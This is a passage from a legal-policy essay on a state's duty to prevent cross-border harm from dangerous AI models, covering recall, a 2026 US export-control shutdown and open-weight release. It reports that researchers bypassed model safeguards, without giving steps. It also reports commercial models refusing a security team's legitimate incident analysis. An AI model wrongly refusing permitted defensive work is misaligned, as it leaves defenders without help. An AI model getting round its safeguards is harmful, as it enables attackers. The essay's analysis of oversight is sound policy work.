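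Publicly warning that M helps people build weapons might attract users who want to build them. Albania did not face this risk, because telling sailors about a minefield does not give anyone a new mine. A should therefore limit M before it warns the public, or at the same time, and send the details to other governments privately. A confidential message to B's government does not have to wait for a decision about M, so A should send it as soon as the private channel is ready.

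The Prevention Articles suggest what such a message should contain. Article 14 lets a state withhold information that is vital to its security or would expose industrial secrets, but the state must still cooperate in good faith. The Commission thought that good-faith cooperation would include a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of the possible harm. Article 17 requires notice of an emergency "without delay", which the Commission takes to mean as soon as the state learns of it. Where many states are at risk, the Commission suggests that information can pass through international organisations. For M, that could be the OPCW if the weapon is chemical. The BWC has no comparable organisation, so A might have to contact governments one by one.

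### Before M comes back

A should not restore full access just because the developer reports that it has fixed the problem. Under Article 6 of the Prevention Articles, a major change to a hazardous activity needs a fresh authorisation, and a repaired M should need one too. The new tests should include the laboratory's method, since A already knows that the March protocol missed something. They should also be large enough to detect the uplift the laboratory found, which a trial of 40 people might well miss.

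A could reopen M in stages, starting with users it has checked, and ask the laboratory that reported the danger to examine the repaired version. If the new tests show that the laboratory was wrong, A should lift the limits promptly and publish as much of its reasoning as it safely can.

### The ninety-one days

No court has fixed a timetable for reacting to a dangerous AI model. A competent government in A's position might have managed something like this:

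- By 3 September, A has the laboratory's raw results, and the developer has agreed to preserve M's usage logs.
- By 8 September, the institute has repeated a sample of the tests. M no longer gives the help in question, at least for the time being, and A has privately warned other governments.
- By 30 September, A has decided whether these limits are enough or whether to recall M.

A could have taken twice as long over every step and still finished before November, so a delay of 91 days is hard to defend unless something unusual happened. A would have a serious answer if, for example, the laboratory refused to share its data until late October, or the institute's sample wrongly suggested that the finding was a mistake. It would have no serious answer if it accepted the finding in September and spent the next two months discussing M's commercial importance.

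The need for verification probably doesn't excuse the delay by itself either. On the facts given, A imposed no restriction before 1 December, although a temporary limit would have been a small burden compared with the possible harm. If A had imposed a sensible limit in mid-September and the attacker had found a way around it, A might well have complied with a duty of care despite the attack.

### A state needs the power to act

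A may answer that its officials wanted to restrict M but that no statute let them. This is a bad excuse because, under Article 3 of the ILC Articles (the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, 2001), A's own law does not decide whether its conduct was wrongful. Article 32 is narrower and stops a state from relying on its internal law to escape its duties "under this part", meaning the duties that follow a breach, such as stopping the wrongful act and repairing the injury. B would rely on Article 3 before any breach.

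The idea that a state must amend inadequate laws is an old one. During the American Civil War, British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy, and an arbitral tribunal decided the United States' resulting claim against Britain in 1872. Britain argued that the standard was the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The International Law Commission recalls that the tribunal criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral state's duty to amend its laws when they were insufficient. In 1986, after a fire at the Sandoz chemical works polluted the Rhine, Switzerland acknowledged that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry carefully enough.

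A duty of care takes account of what a state can actually do, and a parliament may need weeks to pass even an urgent law. But before it cleared M, A should have given somebody the power to withdraw it, just as the Commission suggests that states can set up monitoring before they approve an activity. While parliament was acting, A could also have asked the developer to act voluntarily, and it needed no new law to warn B.

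A should also write the power into the clearance itself. Article 6 of the Prevention Articles requires a state to act, and if necessary end an authorisation, when the operator breaks its terms, but M's developer may have kept to every term. A would avoid this problem by including a condition that the clearance lapses when the institute receives a credible finding of uplift.

### The powers that exist now

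The European Union has one of the clearest recall powers. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although these are requests, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The amendment of July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act, but the powers over these models are now in force, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains, and the Commission's AI Office exercises them.

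Under the Act, an outside finding can also lead to a recall. Article 90, listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5*, lets a panel of independent scientists alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. The AI Office can then evaluate the model under Article 92. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can appoint experts from the panel for the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission may require measures to reduce that risk. That wording is close to what the International Law Commission expected of a state that asks for a reassessment.

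It is less certain that the AI Office would act quickly. According to Wilson Sonsini, it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers only if these fail. This approach is reasonable for a dispute about paperwork, but a dialogue that lasted until December would not have helped B. The Act does not require the delay, because Article 93 provides only that the AI Office "may" open a dialogue before a measure.

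The Act also leaves a gap for victims abroad, because it defines making a model available on the market as supplying it on the Union market. Withdrawing a model from that market could therefore protect users and victims inside the Union without clearly stopping a European developer from serving customers elsewhere. State A needs the power to control what its developers offer from its territory, wherever the customers live, because B's attacker may never have used M inside A.

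In the United States, CAISI's testing agreements give it no power to order a model's withdrawal. The federal government has wider powers over exports and in emergencies, and its June 2026 order on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows that it can intervene over a particular model. These general powers are less predictable than a recall statute because officials must first decide whether a law written for another purpose applies.

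US state law relies mostly on reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. As enacted, the law gives the state no power to recall a model. It also defines incidents largely by harm that has already happened, so a developer might not have to report an outside laboratory's finding of uplift. If A had only a law like this, it could penalize a developer for failing to report a disaster, but it could not order M offline before one happened.

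### Once the state is in breach

A's duty to deal with M after 1 September comes from the primary rule and exists even if A has done nothing wrong so far. If A breaches that rule, Article 30 of the ILC Articles also requires it to end the wrongful act, if it is still continuing, and to offer assurances and guarantees of non-repetition if the circumstances require them. Under Article 29, A must still perform the original duty, so it could not pay B compensation and leave M as it was.

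When deciding what reasonable care requires, A may weigh M's benefits against the danger. But in the International Law Commission's view, proportionality limits the duty to restore the earlier situation, not the duty to end a continuing breach, so A could not continue a breach on the ground that ending it would be too expensive.

What A must end depends on the rule it broke. If A broke a duty of care, the wrong is its failure to take proper precautions, so a well-designed restriction could end it while most people kept using M. Under the hypothetical availability ban, the wrong is the public's access to serious uplift. A would have to end that access completely, and this duty would date from M's release.

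Guarantees of non-repetition are less common. In the LaGrand case, the United States had failed to tell two German brothers, later executed in Arizona, that they could ask their consulate for help. In 2001 the ICJ held that an American commitment to a programme of better information and training met Germany's request for a general assurance. In 2009, in a dispute over a river between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the court said it would order guarantees only in special circumstances, because courts presume that states will act in good faith.

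B would probably ask A to change its testing protocol and to re-examine every other model that passed under the old one. A court might decline to order this, but A should do it anyway as part of its continuing duty of care, because a protocol that missed M's uplift may have missed similar uplift in other models that are still online.

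## How did the United States handle the recall of Claude Fable 5?

In June 2026 the United States government forced Anthropic to take its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, offline about a day after a warning reached the Treasury Secretary. State A took 91 days to restrict Model M. The US warning concerned help with cyberattacks, not biological or chemical weapons, and no international claim was at stake, so the episode cannot show how a court would apply a duty of prevention. But the US government's position was close to State A's in September, because it had reportedly approved Fable only days before acting against the model.

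### Eighteen days under export controls

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

People close to the matter said that Department of Commerce agencies had tested Fable and approved its launch, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said only that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected. Only the first account describes something close to a clearance. Neither approval nor silence had formal legal status, because the president's executive order of 2 June expressly ruled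 out compulsory licensing or preclearance of models, as the law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Events then moved quickly:

- **11 June.** Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers have found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon has already told Anthropic.
- **12 June, about 1 p.m.** Officials telephone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take both models down, by the account of a source at the company.
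- **12 June, 5:21 p.m.** A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reaches Anthropic. The company now needs a licence before it gives any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model.
- **12 June, about 10 p.m.** Anthropic has shut off both models for everyone, because it cannot reliably check its users' nationality.
- **26 June.** The Commerce Department lets a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again.
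- **30 June.** It lifts the controls on both models.
- **1 July.** Fable returns to the public.

Anthropic re-released Fable with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's answers. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless programming work more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most powerful models, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

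### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

Officials say they tried persuasion first. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser: the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when Anthropic refused. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes three calls in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the safeguards to senior officials. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that the government felt it had "proof".

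Anthropic's side disputes this. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company said that on the first call, the caller demanded that Fable be taken down but gave no details, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. That evening, Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which called the flaw narrow and said the demonstration the company had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

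The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic still had Fable online when Lutnick's letter arrived, and it explained in its statement why it thought withdrawing the model was unjustified. It remains disputed whether the company also refused to fix the model. Security experts told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that a fix would take weeks. If so, Anthropic could have been willing to work on one and still have had nothing to offer that afternoon except a shutdown.

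For a state in A's position, the dispute mainly affects which measure to choose. If a developer refuses to act, the state has good reason to use compulsory powers rather than leave a dangerous model online. If the officials are right, they did roughly what A should do when a company will not cooperate. If Anthropic is right, the officials might have achieved the same protection with a less drastic measure.

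### What had Amazon's researchers found?

Fable had identified software vulnerabilities for the researchers and, in one case, had written code showing how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. On those results, Amazon's finding shows little or no uplift, because an attacker could have got the same help from other models.

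Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but many outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with its contents. In an *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, security professionals including Alex Stamos of the software company Corridor asked Lutnick to lift the controls. They considered Anthropic's models "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and argued that the order took a useful tool away from defenders. They also asked that future regulation rest on scientific evaluation, give companies time to fix problems, and go no further than public safety requires. The letter gathered more than 100 signatures, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The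 signatories wrote of their "understanding" of the research, so some may not have read it.

The evidence most awkward for the government comes from its own testers at CAISI, which is part of the department that issued the order. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But outsiders may find the company's account hard to check, because officials had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

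The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, also gives a reason to take the order seriously. Anthropic itself had judged the version with fewer safeguards too dangerous for general release, so the public version of Fable may be dangerous too if people can easily get around its safeguards. On this view, Amazon's result mattered as evidence about the safeguards, even though the vulnerabilities were minor.

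The strength of the argument depends on what else the bypass could unlock. Fox Business reported that it opened the full cyberattack abilities of the more advanced model, Mythos. Anthropic answered that it exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, and that nobody had found a way to unlock a wide range of them. The government has published nothing to contradict this, and CAISI's reported opinion supports the company. The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of the flaw, although officials could not have been sure of that on 12 June.

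### What a government can check in a day

Officials did not need to settle the argument before imposing a temporary limit. Amazon was a credible source because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026) and so had little reason to exaggerate the problem. The government took about one day, while the hypothetical deadline clause would have allowed 30.

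A day was probably also long enough to check whether other models could do the same thing. Anthropic raised that point in its calls with officials on the Friday. Testers with Amazon's report and access to GPT-5.5 might have had a provisional answer by that evening. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends making this comparison routine. CAISI and the NSA would reproduce a reported bypass, try it on models across the industry, grade its severity and choose a response to match, ranging from a repair to identity checks on users to a complete shutdown.

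In its telephone call, the government went straight to demanding a shutdown within 90 minutes, although Anthropic had offered the model to hundreds of millions of people. A narrower limit may have been possible. Anthropic can adjust how cautiously its classifiers treat cybersecurity requests, and it already sends blocked requests to a less capable model. It could perhaps have diverted nearly all such requests for a week or two while testers looked into the flaw, and left Fable available for everything else. It is unclear how quickly the company could have done this or whether anybody proposed it, and the deadline left little time to find out.

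Anthropic's draft scale for grading bypasses would give the lowest rating to one that gives an attacker no more help than existing tools do. This is sensible for deciding which problem to fix first, but it could mislead a regulator. If five companies sell models that all give the same dangerous help, a regulator who compares each model only with the other four will find that none adds to what attackers can already do, even if the five together have made attacks much easier. For Model M, A should therefore also ask what people could do without any model of that kind. If they could do much less, the existence of rival models is a reason to restrict all of them.

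### Why only Anthropic?

The government took no action against comparable models, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of preventing attacks. If the ability that Amazon demonstrated was dangerous, removing Fable did little to prevent attacks while GPT-5.5 stayed on the market. If it was not dangerous, the demonstration alone was no reason to remove Fable.

An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. This answer is coherent, but it rests on abilities that Amazon's researchers never reached, as far as the public evidence shows. The U.S. government also issued no export order after a broader failure in April, when Britain's AI Security Institute got around GPT-5.5's safeguards. CNAS notes that the institute did this within six hours, using a method that worked across many kinds of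 request.

The government's relations with Anthropic were already bad. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a quarrel over military uses of its models, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cited the June order as proof that he had been right. Other officials said the two matters were unrelated. The government may have later applied its concern more evenly. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reports that in late June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, at the government's request.

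Officials' dislike of a company is generally irrelevant to whether a state breached a duty of prevention. Unequal treatment could still hurt a state in court, because quick action against one model is evidence that the state could also have acted against an equally dangerous rival. Similarly, Iran's protection of diplomatic buildings on other occasions counted against it.

### The missing reasons and the careful return

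Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in his letter but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department for its legal authority, technical evaluations, review process and criteria, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office.

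Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said at a hearing in July that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reported. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. He also said that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one.

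A government may have good reason to keep such an evaluation secret, since a full account of the flaw could help people exploit it. It should still be able to tell the developer what the problem is so that engineers can fix it. It should also keep a dated record of what it knew, which other models it compared, and why it chose one measure over another. If the United States has such a record for 12 June, it would be far better evidence of care than Kessler's assurance.

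The government handled Fable's return better than its removal, and A should handle M's return in much the same way. Anthropic reviewed the report with officials and with Amazon, which had found the flaw. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the repair. Trusted American users regained access to Mythos 5 before the public regained access to Fable.

The terms of the model's return are less satisfactory. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. As Spencer Fane points out, the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic therefore cannot tell which future flaw would bring the controls back. The technical limits have also changed since June. Anthropic says the safeguards on the successor model, Fable 5.1, again permit some discovery of vulnerabilities.

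### An order aimed at foreigners

Read literally, the June order left Fable available to every American citizen and lawful permanent resident, even though the flaw had not been fixed. It stopped American attackers from using the model only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A company that checked its customers' passports could have obeyed the order and kept selling the model in the United States.

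The order also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately released with fewer safeguards to users it trusted, so a way around Fable's safeguards revealed nothing new about it. An earlier dispute may help explain why Mythos was included. A couple of weeks before, the White House had threatened export controls after learning that Mythos had reached a foreign organisation that it said had ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had cut off the organisation without needing the threat (*They screwed us*, 2026). Export controls make more sense as a response to worries about foreign access than to Amazon's report, and officials in a hurry may have used the power they already had in mind.

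It was unclear whether the government had the power to impose the controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the government's letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. It is also doubtful that giving people access to a model over the internet counts as exporting it, since users never receive its code or parameters. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible, but points out that a control on the parameters could have barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the model they were supposed to repair. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

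 The plaintiff, Legion Legaltech, argued that use of a hosted model is not the kind of release that export law covers.

The choice of law also affected who lost protection. Export controls protect the exporting country's own security, whereas a duty to prevent cross-border harm protects other states. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes how some of those states were relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems when the order cut them off. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the Financial Times that export controls were very poorly suited to the government's aim, because allies were supposed to be using the model for their defence just then. The European Commission, which had only recently gained access, said it was assessing the consequences. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent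 on foreign technology could be cut off overnight.

The allies also waited longest. On 26 June the government eased the restrictions for American organisations and their foreign employees, but on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its international partners. A week before the order, a presidential memorandum had stated that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which American national security staff depend. Allied governments could reasonably have wanted the same assurance from Washington.

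The United States would probably have complied with the hypothetical care clause. A state breaches such a clause by doing too little, and within a day of Jassy's warning nobody could use Fable. An excessive order may wrong the company or break domestic law without breaching a duty to prevent harm. But the result depended on Anthropic's inability to sort its users by nationality. If State A issued the same order to a developer that could sort them, an attacker with A's passport could still use M, while defenders in B would lose whatever protection it gave them. A would do better to order the developer to stop the dangerous help for every user and to let vetted defenders in B keep the access they need.

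## What if the model has been published and cannot be taken back?

Suppose that on 1 April the developer publishes Model M's *weights* instead of keeping them on its own computers. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. M is now an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download, copy and run on hardware they own or rent. By 1 September, when the laboratory reports that M gives serious weapons uplift, people in dozens of countries have copies. State A can order the developer to remove the download, but it can't delete those copies.

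The developer also can't see how people use private copies of the model. With a hosted model, it could look for suspicious requests, ban accounts and repair a safeguard for everyone at once. As Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a repaired version helps only if the companies that built products on M choose to install it. There may also be no usage logs for B to use as evidence of when the attacker got his help.

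Users can also remove the safeguards, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as much easier with open-weight models than with closed ones. Most people have neither the skill nor the wish to do this. But one competent group can publish an altered copy for everyone else, so A could not rely on M's refusals when it cleared M.

Size still limits who can run a model. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised chips for its Kimi K3, whereas the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model from 2025, runs on one. If M is like Kimi K3, many users will depend on companies to host it, and A can regulate the companies on its territory. If M is like gpt-oss, an attacker can run it without a hosting company.

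### How strong are open-weight models?

According to Commey, Britain's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

Another official result from that month looks more reassuring. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall in the joint British and American assessment that NIST published on 23 July, while leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Both findings can be right, because models have been improving so quickly that scores can go from poor to good in a few months.

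The gap may be smaller in biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI found gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risks. But the test measured only how well the models answer questions, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed that answering questions can be very different from growing a virus.

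The Kimi K3 assessment also shows how little a foreign evaluator can do. Moonshot published the weights four days after the assessment appeared. The British and American institutes could warn people about the model, but their governments had no power to clear or refuse it, and only China could have stopped its release.

### Has the breach ended, or does it continue?

Suppose A broke an obligation by letting the developer publish M. B will want to know whether that breach ended in April or is still going on. Under Article 14(1) of the ILC Articles, a breach by a completed act occurs when the state performs the act, even if its effects last. Under Article 14(2), a breach by a continuing act lasts for as long as the act goes on and conflicts with the obligation.

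According to the International Law Commission's commentary, which Crawford reprints in *The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility*, an act does not continue merely because its consequences do. When a state expropriates a factory through a formal legal process, the act is complete when the title passes, however long the owner suffers from the loss. The unlawful detention of a diplomat, by contrast, continues until the state releases the diplomat.

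A will compare publishing M to the expropriation. B will prefer another of the Commission's examples, forced disappearance, which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights treats as continuing until somebody accounts for the missing person. A can answer that a state responsible for a disappearance can usually still account for the person and is failing to do so, whereas A cannot take M back.

Whether the breach continues after publication depends on the rule. The hypothetical deadline clause forbids a state to permit a release without first assessing the model. If A had skipped the assessment, that breach would have been complete on 1 April. The hypothetical availability ban forbids A to let the public obtain a dangerous model "from its territory", so the breach continues as long as A leaves up a download that it could remove. If A removes the last such download on 1 December, the breach has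 lasted 244 days, the same as it would have with a hosted model. This is odd because only the hosted model would have stopped being dangerous on that date.

B may invoke Article 14(3) to argue for a longer breach under the care clause. Under that article, a failure to prevent an event lasts as long as the event does, and M is still available somewhere. That rule alone would leave A in breach until the last copy disappeared, whatever A did in the meantime. But the event must also remain "not in conformity" with the obligation. Once A is doing everything a careful state could do, M's survival abroad no longer conflicts with a duty of care.

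On the better view, A may have committed two breaches. The first, letting the developer publish M, was a completed act. The second, failing to do what it still could after the laboratory's warning, was an omission that continued until A acted.

The distinction matters if A accepted the ban only on 1 June, because leaving the official download online after that date would still breach it. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly about land that Greece had seized before accepting the Court's power to hear individual complaints. The Court could hear the owners' case because the interference with their property was continuing.

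Whether the breach is continuing also affects what B can demand, because A can stop a breach only while it continues and can only make reparation once it has ended. After French agents sank a Greenpeace ship, the *Rainbow Warrior*, in New Zealand in 1985, France agreed to keep two of them on a Pacific island for three years, but let them leave early. An arbitral tribunal held in 1990 that this was a continuing breach and that its length affected the reparation due. The three years had run out by then, however, so France no longer had to send the agents back. Likewise, a long delay by A could increase what it owes B even if A has nothing left to stop.

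### Does irreversibility demand more care before release?

Tse and colleagues argue that a state or developer should treat an ability as dangerous at a lower level if the weights are going to be public, because there will be no access controls to limit the harm from a mistake. The case law gives this some support. In the dispute over the Danube, the ICJ held that protecting the environment requires vigilance and prevention because the damage is often irreversible and reparation has limits. An epidemic also does harm that is often irreversible and that reparation can only partly remedy.

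The invented figures from the discussion of recall show how large the difference could be. If M is dangerous, it adds $100 million of expected harm each week. Suppose the institute thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its clearance is wrong.

1. If M is hosted, A expects to discover a mistake and restrict M within 26 weeks. The expected harm is 0.05 × 26 × $100 million = $130 million.
2. If the weights are public, the harm continues until M gives attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. If that takes 156 weeks, the expected harm is 0.05 × 156 × $100 million = $780 million.
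3. To bring the second figure down to the first, the institute would have to cut its chance of error to a sixth, or about 0.8 per cent.

The expected harm depends mostly on the 156 weeks. If equally capable models become available after 26 weeks, publication adds nothing to the expected harm on these figures. The lag of four to seven months suggests that substitutes for many abilities arrive that quickly. But, as with Fable, comparing a model only with its rivals can hide the danger they pose together.

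Part of the case against extra care is that open models are useful. Researchers can examine them directly, hospitals can keep patients' data on their own machines, and communities can adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument is that open models prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

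Publishing a model can also help defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models. Commey recounts that the company's security team first gave the records of the attack to commercial models, which refused to analyse them because their safeguards wrongly flagged the material as an attack. The team completed the analysis with an open-weight Chinese model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines. This is a single incident, and a provider could fix the problem by giving vetted defenders wider access.

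Commey also argues formally that withholding a model may delay defenders more than sophisticated adversaries. Suppose that members of a group find a substitute for the model at a rate λ per year. The chance that a member still has none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), and publication helps only members without one. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, about 39 per cent of the adversaries and 50 per cent of the defenders would still lack a substitute, so publication would give new access to a larger share of the defenders.

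Opportunistic attackers, however, may have a λ close to zero, in which case publication gives them almost the whole benefit of the model. Commey accepts that this and the harm from being unable to withdraw the model can reverse the result, and that nobody has measured the rates. The argument is also more persuasive for software than for disease, because defenders can use M to fix a program faster than they can use it against a new virus.

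So A owed more care before letting the developer publish M, at least if M had any plausible use in making biological weapons. It did not have to refuse, but it should have tested what a skilled group could do with M after modifying it, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss. It could also have asked the developer to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot says it removed cyber-related data when it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Tse and colleagues consider filtering training data one of the most durable defences, though not a complete one.

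The simplest precaution is to delay publishing the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service for eleven days before it published the weights. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for 264 days after announcing it. If A had allowed only hosted access to M for the first six months, the laboratory's result would have arrived a month before anyone could download the weights, but a delay of eleven days would have been too short to make a difference.

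Delaying publication does not settle every argument about a model's safety. The Chinese company Z.ai gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, and Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at the company, present this as good practice. In September, Anthropic still argued that the published model posed a major cyberattack risk. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so neither company is neutral.

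### What State A can still do

The ordinary duty to recall a dangerous model cannot reach copies that A does not control, and whether impossibility excuses A is a question about defences. But a duty of care still covers whatever A can do. After 1 September, A could:

- remove the official download, and order companies in A that host M to stop serving it or to block its help with weapons;
- warn other governments, tell them which versions are dangerous, and ask them to act against copies on their own territory;
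- halt the release of M's successors until its institute has tested them with the laboratory's method;
- tighten controls on whatever an attacker still needs, such as dangerous chemicals or made-to-order DNA.

The last measure may be the most useful because it works whichever copy of the model the attacker has. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence may have to order DNA from a company, and A can require companies to check both the customer and the sequence. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of what AI agents can do in biology, lists stronger screening of such orders among the possible protections. A's rules would not bind suppliers abroad, so A has good reason to warn other governments early. If M helps with cyberattacks, the equivalent measure is to use M to find security flaws and report them to the companies that can fix them.

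Warnings are harder to time than with a hosted model, because A cannot limit M first. Attackers may learn from a public warning which file to look for while they can still get it. A should therefore begin with confidential messages to governments and DNA suppliers, unless the laboratory has already published enough to make secrecy pointless.

A may object, with some justification, that none of this will achieve much alone. Commey observes that American controls on chips cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained, and that China's rules for AI services give it no power to recall copies held abroad. China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools in October 2026, but these would not affect copies that people elsewhere already have either.

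In the Bosnia case, however, the ICJ did not let a state excuse inaction by proving that its efforts would have failed. Removing the official download takes little effort and will stop at least some casual users, so A has no good reason to leave it up. The objection is stronger against burdensome measures that would achieve almost nothing. Making it a crime to possess M, for example, would mainly punish A's own researchers and would not stop an attacker in another country.

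### The states that host or modify copies

Suppose a website in State C offers a copy of M, and a company in State D adapts M for biology and publishes the result. Neither state cleared M. B may still have a claim against both, because Article IV of the BWC and the Corfu Channel duty can apply to them on the same terms as to A, with the same difficulties.

C's position depends mainly on what it knew. Before September it had little reason to suspect M, especially if it had seen A's clearance. A's warning allows C to act and makes it hard for C to plead ignorance later. If C then leaves the copy online for three months, B has much the same complaint about C's conduct that autumn as about A's.

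D's case is harder. If M gave no serious uplift until D's company modified it, A will say that its clearance was correct. That defence works if the modification was new or very difficult, but not if a careful tester would have tried it in March, because A was deciding whether to release a model that anybody could modify. D may also have failed to supervise its company. A treaty should say when a modified model counts as a new release that needs its own assessment, since testing every small variant would be impossible and exempting all modified models would make the duty easy to avoid.

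Under Article 47, if several states are responsible for the *same* wrongful act, an injured state may hold each of them responsible for it. This would apply if A and C had cleared M together through a joint institute. In 1992 the ICJ let Nauru proceed against Australia alone over damage from phosphate mining, although Australia had administered the island together with Britain and New Zealand.

A, C and D did different things at different times, so Article 47 does not directly apply. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, each state then answers for its own conduct under its own obligations, as when several states separately pollute the same river. B would have to prove a breach by each of them. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* considers how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might each contribute to an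 attack. Such a combination seems more likely with a published model than with a hosted one.

A cannot assume that it owes only a third of the damage just because three states failed. In the Corfu Channel case, another state had apparently laid the mines, but this did not reduce Albania's responsibility for failing to warn the ships. Crawford reports that international practice generally does not support reducing reparation merely because something else also caused the injury. But in 2022, when the ICJ decided what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it said that one actor may sometimes have to repair the whole injury, while in other situations a court should divide responsibility for the injury among those who contributed.

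If an attack causes a single epidemic, nobody can say which deaths resulted from A's clearance and which from C's delay, so it makes sense to hold each state that caused it fully responsible. The evidence may still distinguish the two states' contributions. If the attacker first downloaded M from C's website in October, after A had removed its own copies and warned C, A's conduct in the autumn did not contribute to the attack, though its clearance in March might have.

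Article 47 bars an injured state such as B from recovering more than its loss and leaves the responsible states free to seek contributions from one another. The same limit should apply where their breaches are separate. If B lost $900 million and A paid $600 million, B could recover at most $300 million from C and D together.

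## Can a state defend itself by saying that it acted in good faith?

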